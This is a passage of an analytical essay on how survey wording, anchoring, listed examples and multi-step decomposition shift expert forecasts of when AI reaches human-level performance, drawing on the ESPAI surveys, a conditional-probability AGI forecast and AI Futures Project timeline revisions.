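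They argue that an earlier date in 2019 makes it "certain" that researchers' beliefs had changed, because the new wording asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public, while the old one asked only when it would be feasible. That claim is too strong, because the fixed-years respondents were also shown much nearer years in 2019, and both anchoring and partition dependence would then lead them to give earlier dates. Some of the shift is surely real, since language models had improved a great deal in those three years. Comparing only the fixed-probabilities respondents, who saw the same 10, 50 and 90 percent in both surveys, would give a better estimate of how much of it is real.

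Partition dependence cannot be the main reason for the gap in HLMI dates, because it should make the fixed-years answers earlier, and they were later. Splitting probability equally among the intervals marked out by 10, 20 and 40 years gives 25, 50 and 75 percent, which puts the median at 20 years. In 2022 this should have drawn the fixed-years group's median from 29 years towards 20, but it was 46. The panel's answers of 1, 4 and 10 percent are also far from an equal split. Partition dependence could still have an effect if researchers' real median is later than 46 years and something else makes the fixed-probabilities answers too early.

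### Overconfidence, misreading and the wording itself

The psychologist Peter Juslin and colleagues found that people tend to be more overconfident when they produce a range of values for a given probability than when they judge the probability of a given range. In a timeline survey, respondents who are given probabilities and asked for years should therefore put their 10 percent and 90 percent years too close together, while those who are given years and asked for probabilities should give flatter curves.

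If overconfidence were the only cause, the fixed-years curve would be flatter but have the same median, so it would reach 10 percent sooner and 90 percent later than the fixed-probabilities curve. In the panel it was flatter, but it also reached 10 percent later, after 20 years rather than 17 in 2016 and after 40 rather than 20 in 2019. Overconfidence may therefore explain part of the difference, but not why the whole curve is later.

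Some respondents may simply misunderstand the fixed-years question. The probability they give for year 20 should include the probability they gave for year 10. Someone who misses this might instead divide 100 percent among the periods, giving 20 percent to the first decade, 30 to the second and 50 to the following twenty years. This person means that HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years. The analyst reads the answers as 20 percent by year 10, 30 by year 20 and 50 by year 40, which doubles the person's median from 20 years to 40.

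ESPAI's cleaning rules catch only some of the respondents who misread the question as asking for shares of 100 percent. In 2023 Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers, from 206 people, because the probabilities fell over time, which cumulative probabilities can't do. They removed another 117 answers that added up to 100 percent, but only from people who had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. A respondent who misread every question but whose shares always rose would have stayed in. Misreading shifts dates in the same direction as the observed effect, and 206 people out of about 2,750 is enough to take it seriously. But it can't explain the panel's results, because the median fixed-years answers there came nowhere near adding up to 100.

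The wording may matter too. "How many years from now will HLMI exist" more or less implies that it will exist, and the survey then asks when the chance reaches 90 percent. Respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever exist can write "never", which Grace and colleagues code as 100 million years, but they have to reject the question's premise to do so. "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" lets them express the same doubt with a small number. This difference would make fixed-probabilities dates too early, particularly for sceptics. An experiment could test this by offering a "never" box in both formats and checking whether the gap between their dates closes.

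None of the published surveys separates these explanations, since each compares one set of years with one set of probabilities. A survey that randomly gave some respondents 5, 15 and 30 years and others 20, 50 and 100 would be much more informative. If anchoring or partition dependence is strong, the second group should give later dates.

### Examples and dates shown to the public

The largest effect of this kind appeared when Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. According to Grace and colleagues, answers to different versions of the question were nearly six orders of magnitude apart, and people gave much lower estimates when the question included example odds of unlikely events. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 5 percent and one in 20 million.

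The fall from 5 percent to one in 20 million is alarming, but it is only five percentage points. A fall of that size in the chance of HLMI within ten years would change the start of the curve a great deal but barely move the median date, which depends on probabilities near 50 percent. Example odds are mostly a problem for anyone using the small probabilities in a forecast, such as the 2 percent chance within ten years that the panel gave in 2016.

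Grace and colleagues suggest that experts may also react less strongly than the public because they know about AI and have quantitative training. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with unlikely events, gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, whereas example odds lowered the public's estimates. This is weak evidence, because people who are already worried probably think about the subject more.

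ESPAI's own experiments are only slightly more helpful. The 2023 survey included three differently worded questions about human extinction. The median answers were all 5 or 10 percent, but none of the questions tested the effect of example odds. Half of the people who answered a question about AI safety research also saw an extra example of such research, on reducing bias. Their views on how much society should prioritize the field were no different from the other half's. So an example doesn't always change the answer, though an example without numbers is a much weaker prompt than a list of odds.

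An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang (the lead author of the 2019 survey) comes closer to testing whether a supplied date affects people's own forecasts. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups each read a different year, 2026, 2030 or 2060, in which experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in a wide range of professions. The fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated.

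Reading about the technology led people to predict automation somewhat sooner, but giving them a nearer date instead of a more distant one did not meaningfully change their forecasts. Their support for retraining or a universal basic income also hardly changed. UC Merced describes their anxiety inconsistently, saying in one place that the shorter timelines increased it slightly and in another that only the 2060 timeline increased it significantly. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

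A 34-year difference in the supplied date barely affected the Americans' forecasts, but AI researchers could be more or less susceptible to the 10, 20 and 40 years supplied in ESPAI. The Americans read a claim they could disbelieve, and 2026 may have struck them as absurd, whereas the years in ESPAI's questions come with no claim to reject. The Americans were also thinking partly about their own jobs, which they know well. AI researchers know AI well, but only 7.6 percent of those in the 2023 survey said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Many may have been working out a date for the first time, and a new opinion is probably easier to shift than an old one.

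### Which format is more accurate

No study has shown which format gives more accurate dates for AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found "no clear guidance" in the forecasting literature, which is why ESPAI averages the two. Five years later, Zhang and colleagues still left both this question and the cause of the effect to future research. Averaging is reasonable given this uncertainty, but if only one format is biased, the average will still be off by about half that bias.

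Another set of ESPAI questions supplies neither years nor probabilities. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. In 2023 a straight-line projection from these answers gave a median of 19 years, close to the 17 years of the fixed-probabilities format. The agreement may well be a coincidence, because the projection concerns single areas of research, and human-level performance in half of them would not amount to HLMI. The projection also assumes a constant rate of progress, although 60 percent of respondents reported acceleration.

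A proper test of the two formats would use ESPAI's narrower tasks, because forecasts for some of them can be checked long before those for HLMI. In 2023 each of the 39 tasks received around 250 estimates, roughly half in each format, since each respondent used the same format throughout. The anonymized data are public, so anyone could score the two formats separately once enough of the tasks have clear outcomes. The format that does better on tasks a few years away might not do better on HLMI, but the organizers would at least have a reason to weight the formats unequally.

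## Experiments on listing the parts of a whole

ESPAI respondents who are asked when all occupations will be automated (FAOL) first give dates for five individual occupations, including truck driver and one they name themselves as likely to be among the last to be automated. Respondents who are asked about all tasks (HLMI) are not asked about these occupations. Most people in both groups also give dates for a few narrow tasks at some point in the survey. In 2023, they each got four tasks drawn at random from a set of 39 that included folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker.

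A respondent who has to date "every task" can't consider them all, so she probably thinks of a handful and judges the rest by those. If she has just dated laundry and poker, she may picture thousands of chores and games about as hard. If she has just named the job she expects machines to master last, she will still have it in mind when she dates "all occupations". The lists could therefore widen the gap between the two dates.

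### What came before each question

This explanation works only if respondents saw the examples before they dated the whole. They did see the occupations first, but in 2022 the tasks came afterwards. AI Impacts has published that year's questionnaire, and its progress labels place the HLMI question and the FAOL sequence in part 1 of 7 and the tasks in part 5. The people who dated HLMI in 2022 had therefore seen no examples, yet that round produced the widest gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Easy tasks cannot have caused that gap, though the list of occupations still could have.

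The order in 2023 is harder to establish. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" without saying which ones moved. If the tasks moved to the front, many people in both groups saw them first. Each of the 39 tasks got about 250 answers, and each person answered four, so roughly 2,400 of the 2,778 respondents dated tasks. They must include more than half of the 774 who dated FAOL. AI Impacts also says that the random assignments at different stages of the survey were uncorrelated, apart from the answer format, so neither group should have been given harder tasks than the other. That leaves the occupations as the only list that just the FAOL group saw.

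A change in question order could also affect comparisons between years. According to Grace and colleagues, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average. A smaller shift is natural for the tasks because their dates were much closer to begin with. But if the 2023 respondents dated four mostly easy tasks just before the HLMI question, and the 2022 respondents did not, some of the 13 years could come from the new order. AI Impacts says it can report changes over time accurately because it asks almost identical questions every year, but that is not quite enough if the questions before them have changed. ChatGPT is still the likelier cause of most of the drop, since the FAOL date fell by about the same proportion and its list of occupations was the same in both years.

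### The whole waits for its last part

Something that needs all of its parts arrives only when the last part does. Under the conjunction rule, the chance that two things are both true cannot exceed the chance of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this rule perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. The chance that the whole has arrived by any given year is therefore no higher than the chance for its least likely part, so the median date of the whole can't be earlier than the median date of any part.

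Little else about the whole follows from the dates of its parts. Suppose a milestone needs ten parts, and each has a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2040. In a hundred equally likely futures, each part is then missing from ten. If all ten parts are missing from the same ten futures, the whole arrives by 2040 in the other ninety, a 90 percent chance. If each part is missing from a different ten, every future lacks a part and the chance is zero. If the parts are independent, the chance is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent.

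For AI, the figure for the whole probably lies between 35 and 90 percent, because the same advances in hardware and algorithms would help with many parts at once. Even so, two respondents could give identical dates for all ten parts and very different dates for the whole without either making a mistake in reasoning. A list of examples can influence people so easily partly because it sets only the earliest possible date for the whole and leaves respondents to judge how much later it will come.

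The published dates for 2023 do not meet even that minimum. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents put publishable mathematical theorems 22 years away, HLMI 24 years away, and the solution of a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, 27 years away. By these dates, machines would be able to do every task three years before they could do one of the tasks on the list. The averaged dates for surgeon and AI researcher were also later than the date for HLMI.

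Someone who drew four of the 39 tasks had about a one in ten chance of getting the open mathematics problem. Roughly nine in ten of the people who dated HLMI therefore never gave a date for that problem, and none of them gave dates for surgeons or AI researchers, so the results don't show that individual respondents contradicted themselves.

The case of the mathematics problem is also weaker than it looks. Only about 250 people forecast a date for it, so chance could account for a difference of three years. The fixed-years questions also used a different final year for HLMI than for the tasks, which might shift the fitted curves by a few years. And HLMI requires machines to do tasks better than human workers, but a machine that fails at a problem no mathematician has solved is doing no worse than they are. This last argument doesn't apply to surgery, which people perform every day.

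Still, the groups were random, so if everyone had a worked-out view that obeyed the conjunction rule, the averages would obey it too, apart from noise. More likely, many respondents had no such view and would have noticed the inconsistency only if asked both questions. About 150 people should have dated both HLMI and the open mathematics problem, so counting how many of them put HLMI first in the public data would partly test this explanation.

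FAOL respondents are much less likely to overlook the last occupation to be automated, because they have just named it and dated it. Someone who writes "composer, 80 years" and then gives 50 years for all occupations can see the conflicting answer on the same screen or the one before. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people in the fixed-probabilities format, using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. The table shows how much earlier the 50 percent date was in the 2023 answers.

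| Milestone | Years earlier in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Last occupation, named by the respondent | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |

The FAOL date moved about as much as the date for the last occupation, and far more than the dates for truck drivers or shop assistants. The intervals are very wide, so the match could be partly luck, but it is what we would expect if people worked out the FAOL date from the job they had just named. They may have done so because they understood that full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated, or they may equally have anchored on the number they had just written.

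### Support theory and its exceptions

Psychologists have studied the effect of naming parts mostly with questions that have nothing to do with technology. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A description has more "support" the more evidence for it comes to mind. When someone weighs a hypothesis A against an alternative B, the theory gives the judged probability of A as

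s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Splitting A into named cases leaves the event unchanged but can raise s(A), because the names remind people of cases they had forgotten or make familiar ones more vivid.

In the standard example, people tend to judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Researchers have since found similar effects in judgments about patients' survival, product failures and trial verdicts. Experts show these effects as well as lay people, so AI researchers may be affected despite their knowledge of the field.

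But the effect depends on which cases people see. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied how typical the named cases were. Naming typical cases did not change the judged probability, and naming atypical ones lowered it. In an earlier experiment, for instance, students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" was less likely than death from a natural cause. Support theory in its original form cannot explain this, because it holds that naming cases should never reduce support.

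Sloman and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because people judge the whole mainly by the cases in front of them. On this account, asthma and flu replace the heart attacks and cancers that people would have thought of unprompted, and few people die of asthma. Typical cases have no effect because people would have thought of them anyway. Some researchers in this area tested typical cases with plenty of support and consistently failed to find the increase that support theory predicts. The evidence that naming cases inside a single question raises estimates is therefore weaker than the textbook example suggests.

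A more reliable way to get inflated numbers is to have people judge each case separately and then add up the answers, which often come to more than 100 percent. But Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report in *A note on superadditive probability judgment* that under some conditions the answers add up to less than 100 percent, and they attribute both results partly to differences in how people gather supporting evidence. Something similar could affect the dates for single occupations. A machine-learning researcher may give a late date for surgery because he knows too little about it to think of many reasons why machines would master it soon.

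Experiments on planning are closer to timeline forecasting, because participants estimate a length of time. In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how long they would need for everyday tasks such as holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. Those who first broke the task down into steps predicted longer times than those who did not. In the formatting and food experiments, their predictions were also closer to how long the task took. Breaking a task down helped most when the task had many steps.

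Ten years later Constantinos Hadjichristidis, who had worked with Sloman on the 2004 paper, and two colleagues found that the effect on time estimates also depends on the kind of step named. Naming unusual steps lengthened people's estimates if the steps take a long time and shortened them if the steps take little time. Naming typical steps again had no effect. So listing the steps of a job does not always make it look longer.

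### Which way a list should move a date

Neither kind of experiment applies directly to HLMI. A death counts as natural if any one natural cause was responsible, whereas HLMI requires machines to do every task. The theory can still be applied to the opposite outcome, that HLMI has *not* arrived by 2050, because falling short at any one task, such as surgery or research, is enough to make that true. Each item on a list of requirements is therefore a possible reason for delay, and naming it can add support to "not yet".

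Lists of requirements can move a forecast date in either direction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a respondent finds the evidence for and against HLMI by 2050 equally strong, with a support of 50 on each side. She gives it a 50 percent chance, so 2050 is her median date. If she first works through three hard occupations, the support for "not yet" rises to 75. Her answer falls to 50 out of 125, or 40 percent, and her median date moves past 2050. If she instead dates laundry and poker first, and this keeps her from thinking of harder obstacles that she would otherwise have considered, the support for "not yet" drops to 30. Her answer rises to 50 out of 80, or about 63 percent, and her median date moves to before 2050.

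A list of alternative routes should make the forecast date earlier. If any one of ten approaches to building HLMI would be enough, and each has a 10 percent chance of success by 2050, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 10 and 100 percent, or 65 percent if they are independent. Someone who had thought of only two of these approaches should become more optimistic after seeing the rest. ESPAI's lists contain requirements instead. Reading about surgeons reminds a respondent of something machines must learn to do, but not of the methods by which they might learn it. Listing only requirements could therefore make the FAOL date too late.

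The planning experiments also differ from AI forecasts in how the parts fit together. A person cooking dinner does many of the steps one after another, so forgotten steps add time. AI systems can improve at driving, surgery and mathematics in parallel, so the whole takes as long as its slowest part. A forgotten task matters only if it is slower than everything the respondent had already considered. If she had already considered surgery and expects it to take longer than laundry, reminding her of laundry should not change her HLMI date.

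When a milestone requires every part, listing parts can improve or worsen the forecast, depending on which ones are listed. A respondent reminded of a hard requirement she had overlooked has good reason to give a later date. An easy requirement is never a good reason to give an earlier one, unless she learns something new from its date about how fast AI is improving. If easy tasks made HLMI look closer in 2023, that was almost certainly a mistake, whereas listing occupations may have corrected one. This favours the FAOL date, but only to a limited extent, because respondents who remembered the last occupation still had to guess when machines would master it, and a forecast eighty or a hundred years ahead is little more than a guess.

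Some items in the FAOL sequence are more likely to have an effect than others. Driving and shop work are typical jobs that most people would think of without help, and AI researchers are unlikely to forget AI research. If the results on typical cases apply, these examples should have little effect. The occupation that respondents name themselves is the item most likely to make the FAOL date later, because they have to look for an extreme case. In the planning experiments, unusual, slow parts were the ones that lengthened estimates.

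### A test with the existing answers

The random draw of tasks makes it easy to test whether examples affect the HLMI date. Some respondents drew four easy tasks, while others drew an open problem in mathematics or wiring a new house. If people judge "every task" by the examples they have just seen, those who drew harder tasks should give later dates for HLMI.

Six of the 39 tasks had median dates more than ten years away in 2023. If all tasks were equally likely to come up, a draw of four would include at least one of these six about 50 percent of the time. Apart from those who dated no tasks, the 1,714 people who dated HLMI should therefore split about evenly between those who drew at least one of the six and those who drew none.

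These numbers should be large enough to detect a modest effect. The 2016 round, with 259 answers about HLMI, was just large enough to detect the 29 percent effect of the answer format. With 1,714 answers, and if people disagree about as much as they did then, the smallest detectable difference would be around 12 percent, or about three years for a date 24 years away. A shift large enough to explain much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL would be easy to detect.

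An analyst would have to measure the difficulty of each task by other people's dates rather than the respondent's own. Optimists give early dates for laundry, theorems and HLMI alike, so respondents' dates for the tasks and for HLMI would be correlated even if the examples had no influence. The analyst should also choose the measure of difficulty in advance, because someone who tried several reasonable measures, such as the hardest of the four tasks or the average of the four, could easily find a pattern by chance.

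However, the order of the questions has to be established first, because tasks cannot influence an HLMI date that respondents have already given. For 2022, the test can only serve as a check on the method. The difficulty of the tasks should have no relation to the HLMI dates that year, so finding one would indicate a problem with the analysis or the data. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains only parts of the randomization logic, so extending the test to that round would require the original survey file.

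The question order in the 2022 survey allows a different comparison, because respondents dated either HLMI or the occupations first and were asked about the narrow tasks much later. If thinking about surgeons and the last job to be automated makes people expect slower AI progress in general, the occupations group should have given later dates for the tasks too. If the two groups gave the same task dates, the occupations may still have affected what people think of when they read "all", but they did not change people's view of how fast AI is advancing.

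Nobody appears to have published either analysis, although the 2023 data have been available for more than two years. Until someone does, the claim that examples shift the dates in AI surveys is a hypothesis supported by analogy with experiments on causes of death and holiday shopping. A null result from the task draw would not rule it out, because the existing answers contain no random variation in the list of occupations. All FAOL respondents date the same four occupations and a final one they choose themselves.

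To test the effect of listing the occupations, AI Impacts would need a new experiment, in which it could change the order of the questions for half of its respondents. Some people would date the five occupations before HLMI, and others would date FAOL without seeing the list. If the list causes the gap, the HLMI date should move decades later and the FAOL date decades earlier. If neither date moves, the list is not the cause, and the gap must come from how people understand the words "task" and "occupation" or from something else about the two questions.

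## Forecasts calculated from separate components

Some forecasters use decomposition, calculating a date for the milestone from estimates of its parts. The method is attractive partly because anyone who doubts the result can look for the estimate they disagree with.

How a forecaster combines the parts depends on how they fit together. If a milestone needs every part, she multiplies their probabilities, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier parts have succeeded. If any one of several independent routes would be enough, she multiplies their probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from one. If a quantity is growing towards a threshold, she calculates how long it will take to reach it.

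Decomposition helps when people know the parts better than the whole. Few people could say how many hairdressers work in a city of a million, but most can make a fair guess at how many haircuts a person has in a year and how many a hairdresser does. If those numbers are six and 2,500, the city needs about 2,400 hairdressers.

The errors in the parts also have to be small enough. Suppose a calculation multiplies four estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four, so decomposition is worthwhile only if a direct guess would be worse than that. If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of sixteen. The forecaster can't tell from the arithmetic whether this has happened, or whether the calculation leaves out a route to the milestone.

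### Ten requirements multiplied together

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that can be trained quickly and affordably to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean that AI must already be at work on a large scale by 2043, for less than $25 an hour. They list ten requirements and estimate the chance of meeting each, assuming the earlier ones are met.

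| Requirement by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Mass production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
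| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

Apart from the 16 percent for running costs, none of these probabilities is especially low. Ten steps at 58 percent each would give the same result. Removing all five possible derailments would raise the overall probability only from 0.4 to 1.1 percent.

The estimate for running costs is an example of a component that is no better known than the whole forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) less cost-efficient than the human brain, and they expect it to gain no more than about two of those orders in 15 years. AGI would therefore have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They give an 80 percent chance that its needs will fall within four orders of magnitude of the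 brain's, in either direction. Spreading that 80 percent evenly over the range and splitting the rest equally between the two tails gives a 20 percent chance that AGI needs a thousandth or less, close to their 16 percent. The lowest number in the table therefore comes mostly from a guess whose range spans a factor of 100 million.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of transformative AGI accounts for much of the difference between their forecast and others. Linear interpolation between the 2023 ESPAI answers gives a chance of about 42 percent by 2043 for all tasks (HLMI) and 13 percent for all occupations (FAOL), but those questions cover only whether machines could do the work. Without the requirements for low running costs, robots and mass production, the ten-step calculation gives about 9 percent, more than twenty times the published answer. This figure is rough because Allyn-Feuer and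 Sanders estimated the risks of regulation and war for a world that had already met those requirements. They also think transformative AGI is "rather likely" by 2100.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked this kind of argument years earlier. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and assigned each a 50 percent chance, which makes 1.6 percent overall. After Trump had survived four stages, the same method implied a 25 percent chance of winning, but the prediction market estimate was 74 percent.

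Yudkowsky mainly objects that people fail to imagine what they would believe once the earlier stages had gone well. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged the later stages using his initial model of Trump. A candidate who keeps winning is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his chances at the next stage should rise.

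People also avoid high probabilities. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the market price implied roughly an 80 percent chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90 percent chance that he would then get through the convention. Both numbers would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read the research on overconfidence. But a forecaster who won't use such high numbers can make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into more stages.

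| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

If a forecast multiplies the chances of ten steps, giving each step 90 percent produces an overall chance of about one in three, while giving each 60 percent produces less than one in a hundred. Few people could say with confidence which figure better fits a step such as the arrival of cheap robots. Splitting a step in two should not change the forecast, since a 60 percent chance equals two successive chances of about 77 percent. But people may give each half about 60 percent, much as naming the parts affected judgments in the unpacking experiments.

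The chance that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities, so a critic of a forecast calculated this way has to show that particular numbers are too low or that a step is not needed. Splitting a forecast into components can also make the answer too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this error, which can occur when a forecaster lists many alternative routes to the same outcome. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 40 percent chance that at least one works, but a forecaster who overestimates each at 10 percent gets 65 percent.

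Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether theirs overlooks other routes or ignores the effect of earlier successes on later steps. They answer that their steps are generic enough to cover many kinds of AGI, although they assume AGI will run on conventional semiconductors. They also say they changed their estimates to fit a world on its way to transformative AGI. In such a world they expect chip factories and power plants to be built far faster, but they also expect more war and regulation, because governments and workers would feel threatened.

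This is a serious answer, but it may not go far enough for mass production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that making enough chips will be easy if AGI needs little computation and nearly impossible if it needs a lot. They estimate a 46 percent chance of making enough chips, given that AGI already costs less than $25 an hour. The low cost would most likely mean that AGI needs little computation, so 46 percent seems low. But raising it to 80 percent brings the total to only 0.7 percent, so the claim in the title still holds.

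The estimate would be 12 percent, thirty times higher, if every step were half as likely to fail as the forecasters think. They invite readers to enter their own numbers and warn that it will be hard to get above 10 percent. That is true for readers who broadly share their view of computing costs. For other readers, the calculation is mainly useful for showing which numbers they dispute.

### Models built from other parts

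Forecasters who choose different components can get very different dates. In a 2023 literature review, Wynroe and colleagues compared models of when transformative AI would arrive. The models' median dates included 2052, 2064, one after 2100 and one after 3000. These forecasts are now outdated, since all the models predate most of what AI can do today, but the gap between them is far larger than any framing effect ESPAI has found. Each calculation followed from its inputs, so stating the components and the rule for combining them did not prevent forecasters from choosing unhelpful components.

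ESPAI contains a simple decomposition of its own, which projects a date from how far respondents think their area of AI has come since they began working in it. If an area has covered a fraction f of the distance to human-level performance in y years and continues at the same speed, it needs another y(1 − f)/f years. For a researcher who has worked for ten years, the formula gives ten more years if she thinks her area is halfway there, and thirty if she thinks it has come a quarter of the way. Nobody can measure this fraction, so the forecast depends on her impression, and a modest change in that impression can triple the number of years remaining.

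The 2023 median of 19 years is closer to the 24 that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because the 19 years apply to a typical area. An estimate of 24 years is reasonable if all areas finish at about the same time, but 93 could be right if a few lag far behind.

### What moved the AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, explains its reasons whenever it revises its forecasts, so readers can try to separate the effects of new evidence and new assumptions. For most of 2026, its central milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, its forecasters focused on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would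 rather have AIs alone do its research than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Update | Forecaster | Milestone | Old median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid 2028 |
| April 2026 | Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | early 2032 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | November 2027 |
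| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid 2030 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | around the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2030 | 2027 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

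#### A lower threshold in April

At the time, the model relied on measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system can complete at a given success rate. The forecaster had to decide how fast this horizon was growing and how long it had to be for a system to count as an Automated Coder.

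AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the earlier dates. METR had revised its measurements, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

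The project does not say how much each change moved the date, but a rough calculation is possible if the horizon grows exponentially. Late 2029 was about 45 months away at the start of 2026. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 reduces the wait to 33 months. Lowering the threshold to one-third of its earlier value removes about 1.6 doublings, or another 6 months, which brings the date to early 2028, close to the published one. If the threshold is lowered first, that change accounts for 9 months instead of 6. So a third to a half of Kokotajlo's shift probably came from his new view of what the milestone requires.

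That view was not arbitrary, since it was a reaction to a new model, but no measurement showed that one year was the right threshold. Lifland's date moved at least as far even though he did not lower his threshold, so the evidence about speed could shift a distant date by a year and a half or more.

#### Three new inputs in August

By August the forecasters were unhappy with the threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they add two other ways of dating the milestone. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, their favourite, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers.

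A simple version of the speed-up method needs only three numbers: the present speed-up u, the speed-up U at which the milestone arrives, and the time d in which the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles. The wait is then d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)). Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which give a wait of 21 months and an arrival date of May 2028. The other rows use alternative values from the update.

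| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | 20× | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 20× | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4× | 3.5 months | 20× | 9 months | May 2027 |

The present speed-up matters much more here than the threshold, and it should be the easiest of the three components to know. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought selection effects had biased the result downwards. A survey of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4 times, though people probably overestimate how much a tool helps them. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times is a judgment between those figures.

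The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three. According to the update, its forecasters may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland looked at results from the simple model before setting his own numbers. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same full model, then adjusted the results by hand, and arrived at medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

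According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August forecasts also explicitly assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The earlier forecasts were vague about this, and some forecasters' assumptions differed from what the supplementary material implied. The April and August dates may therefore not describe quite the same scenario.

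#### One report in November

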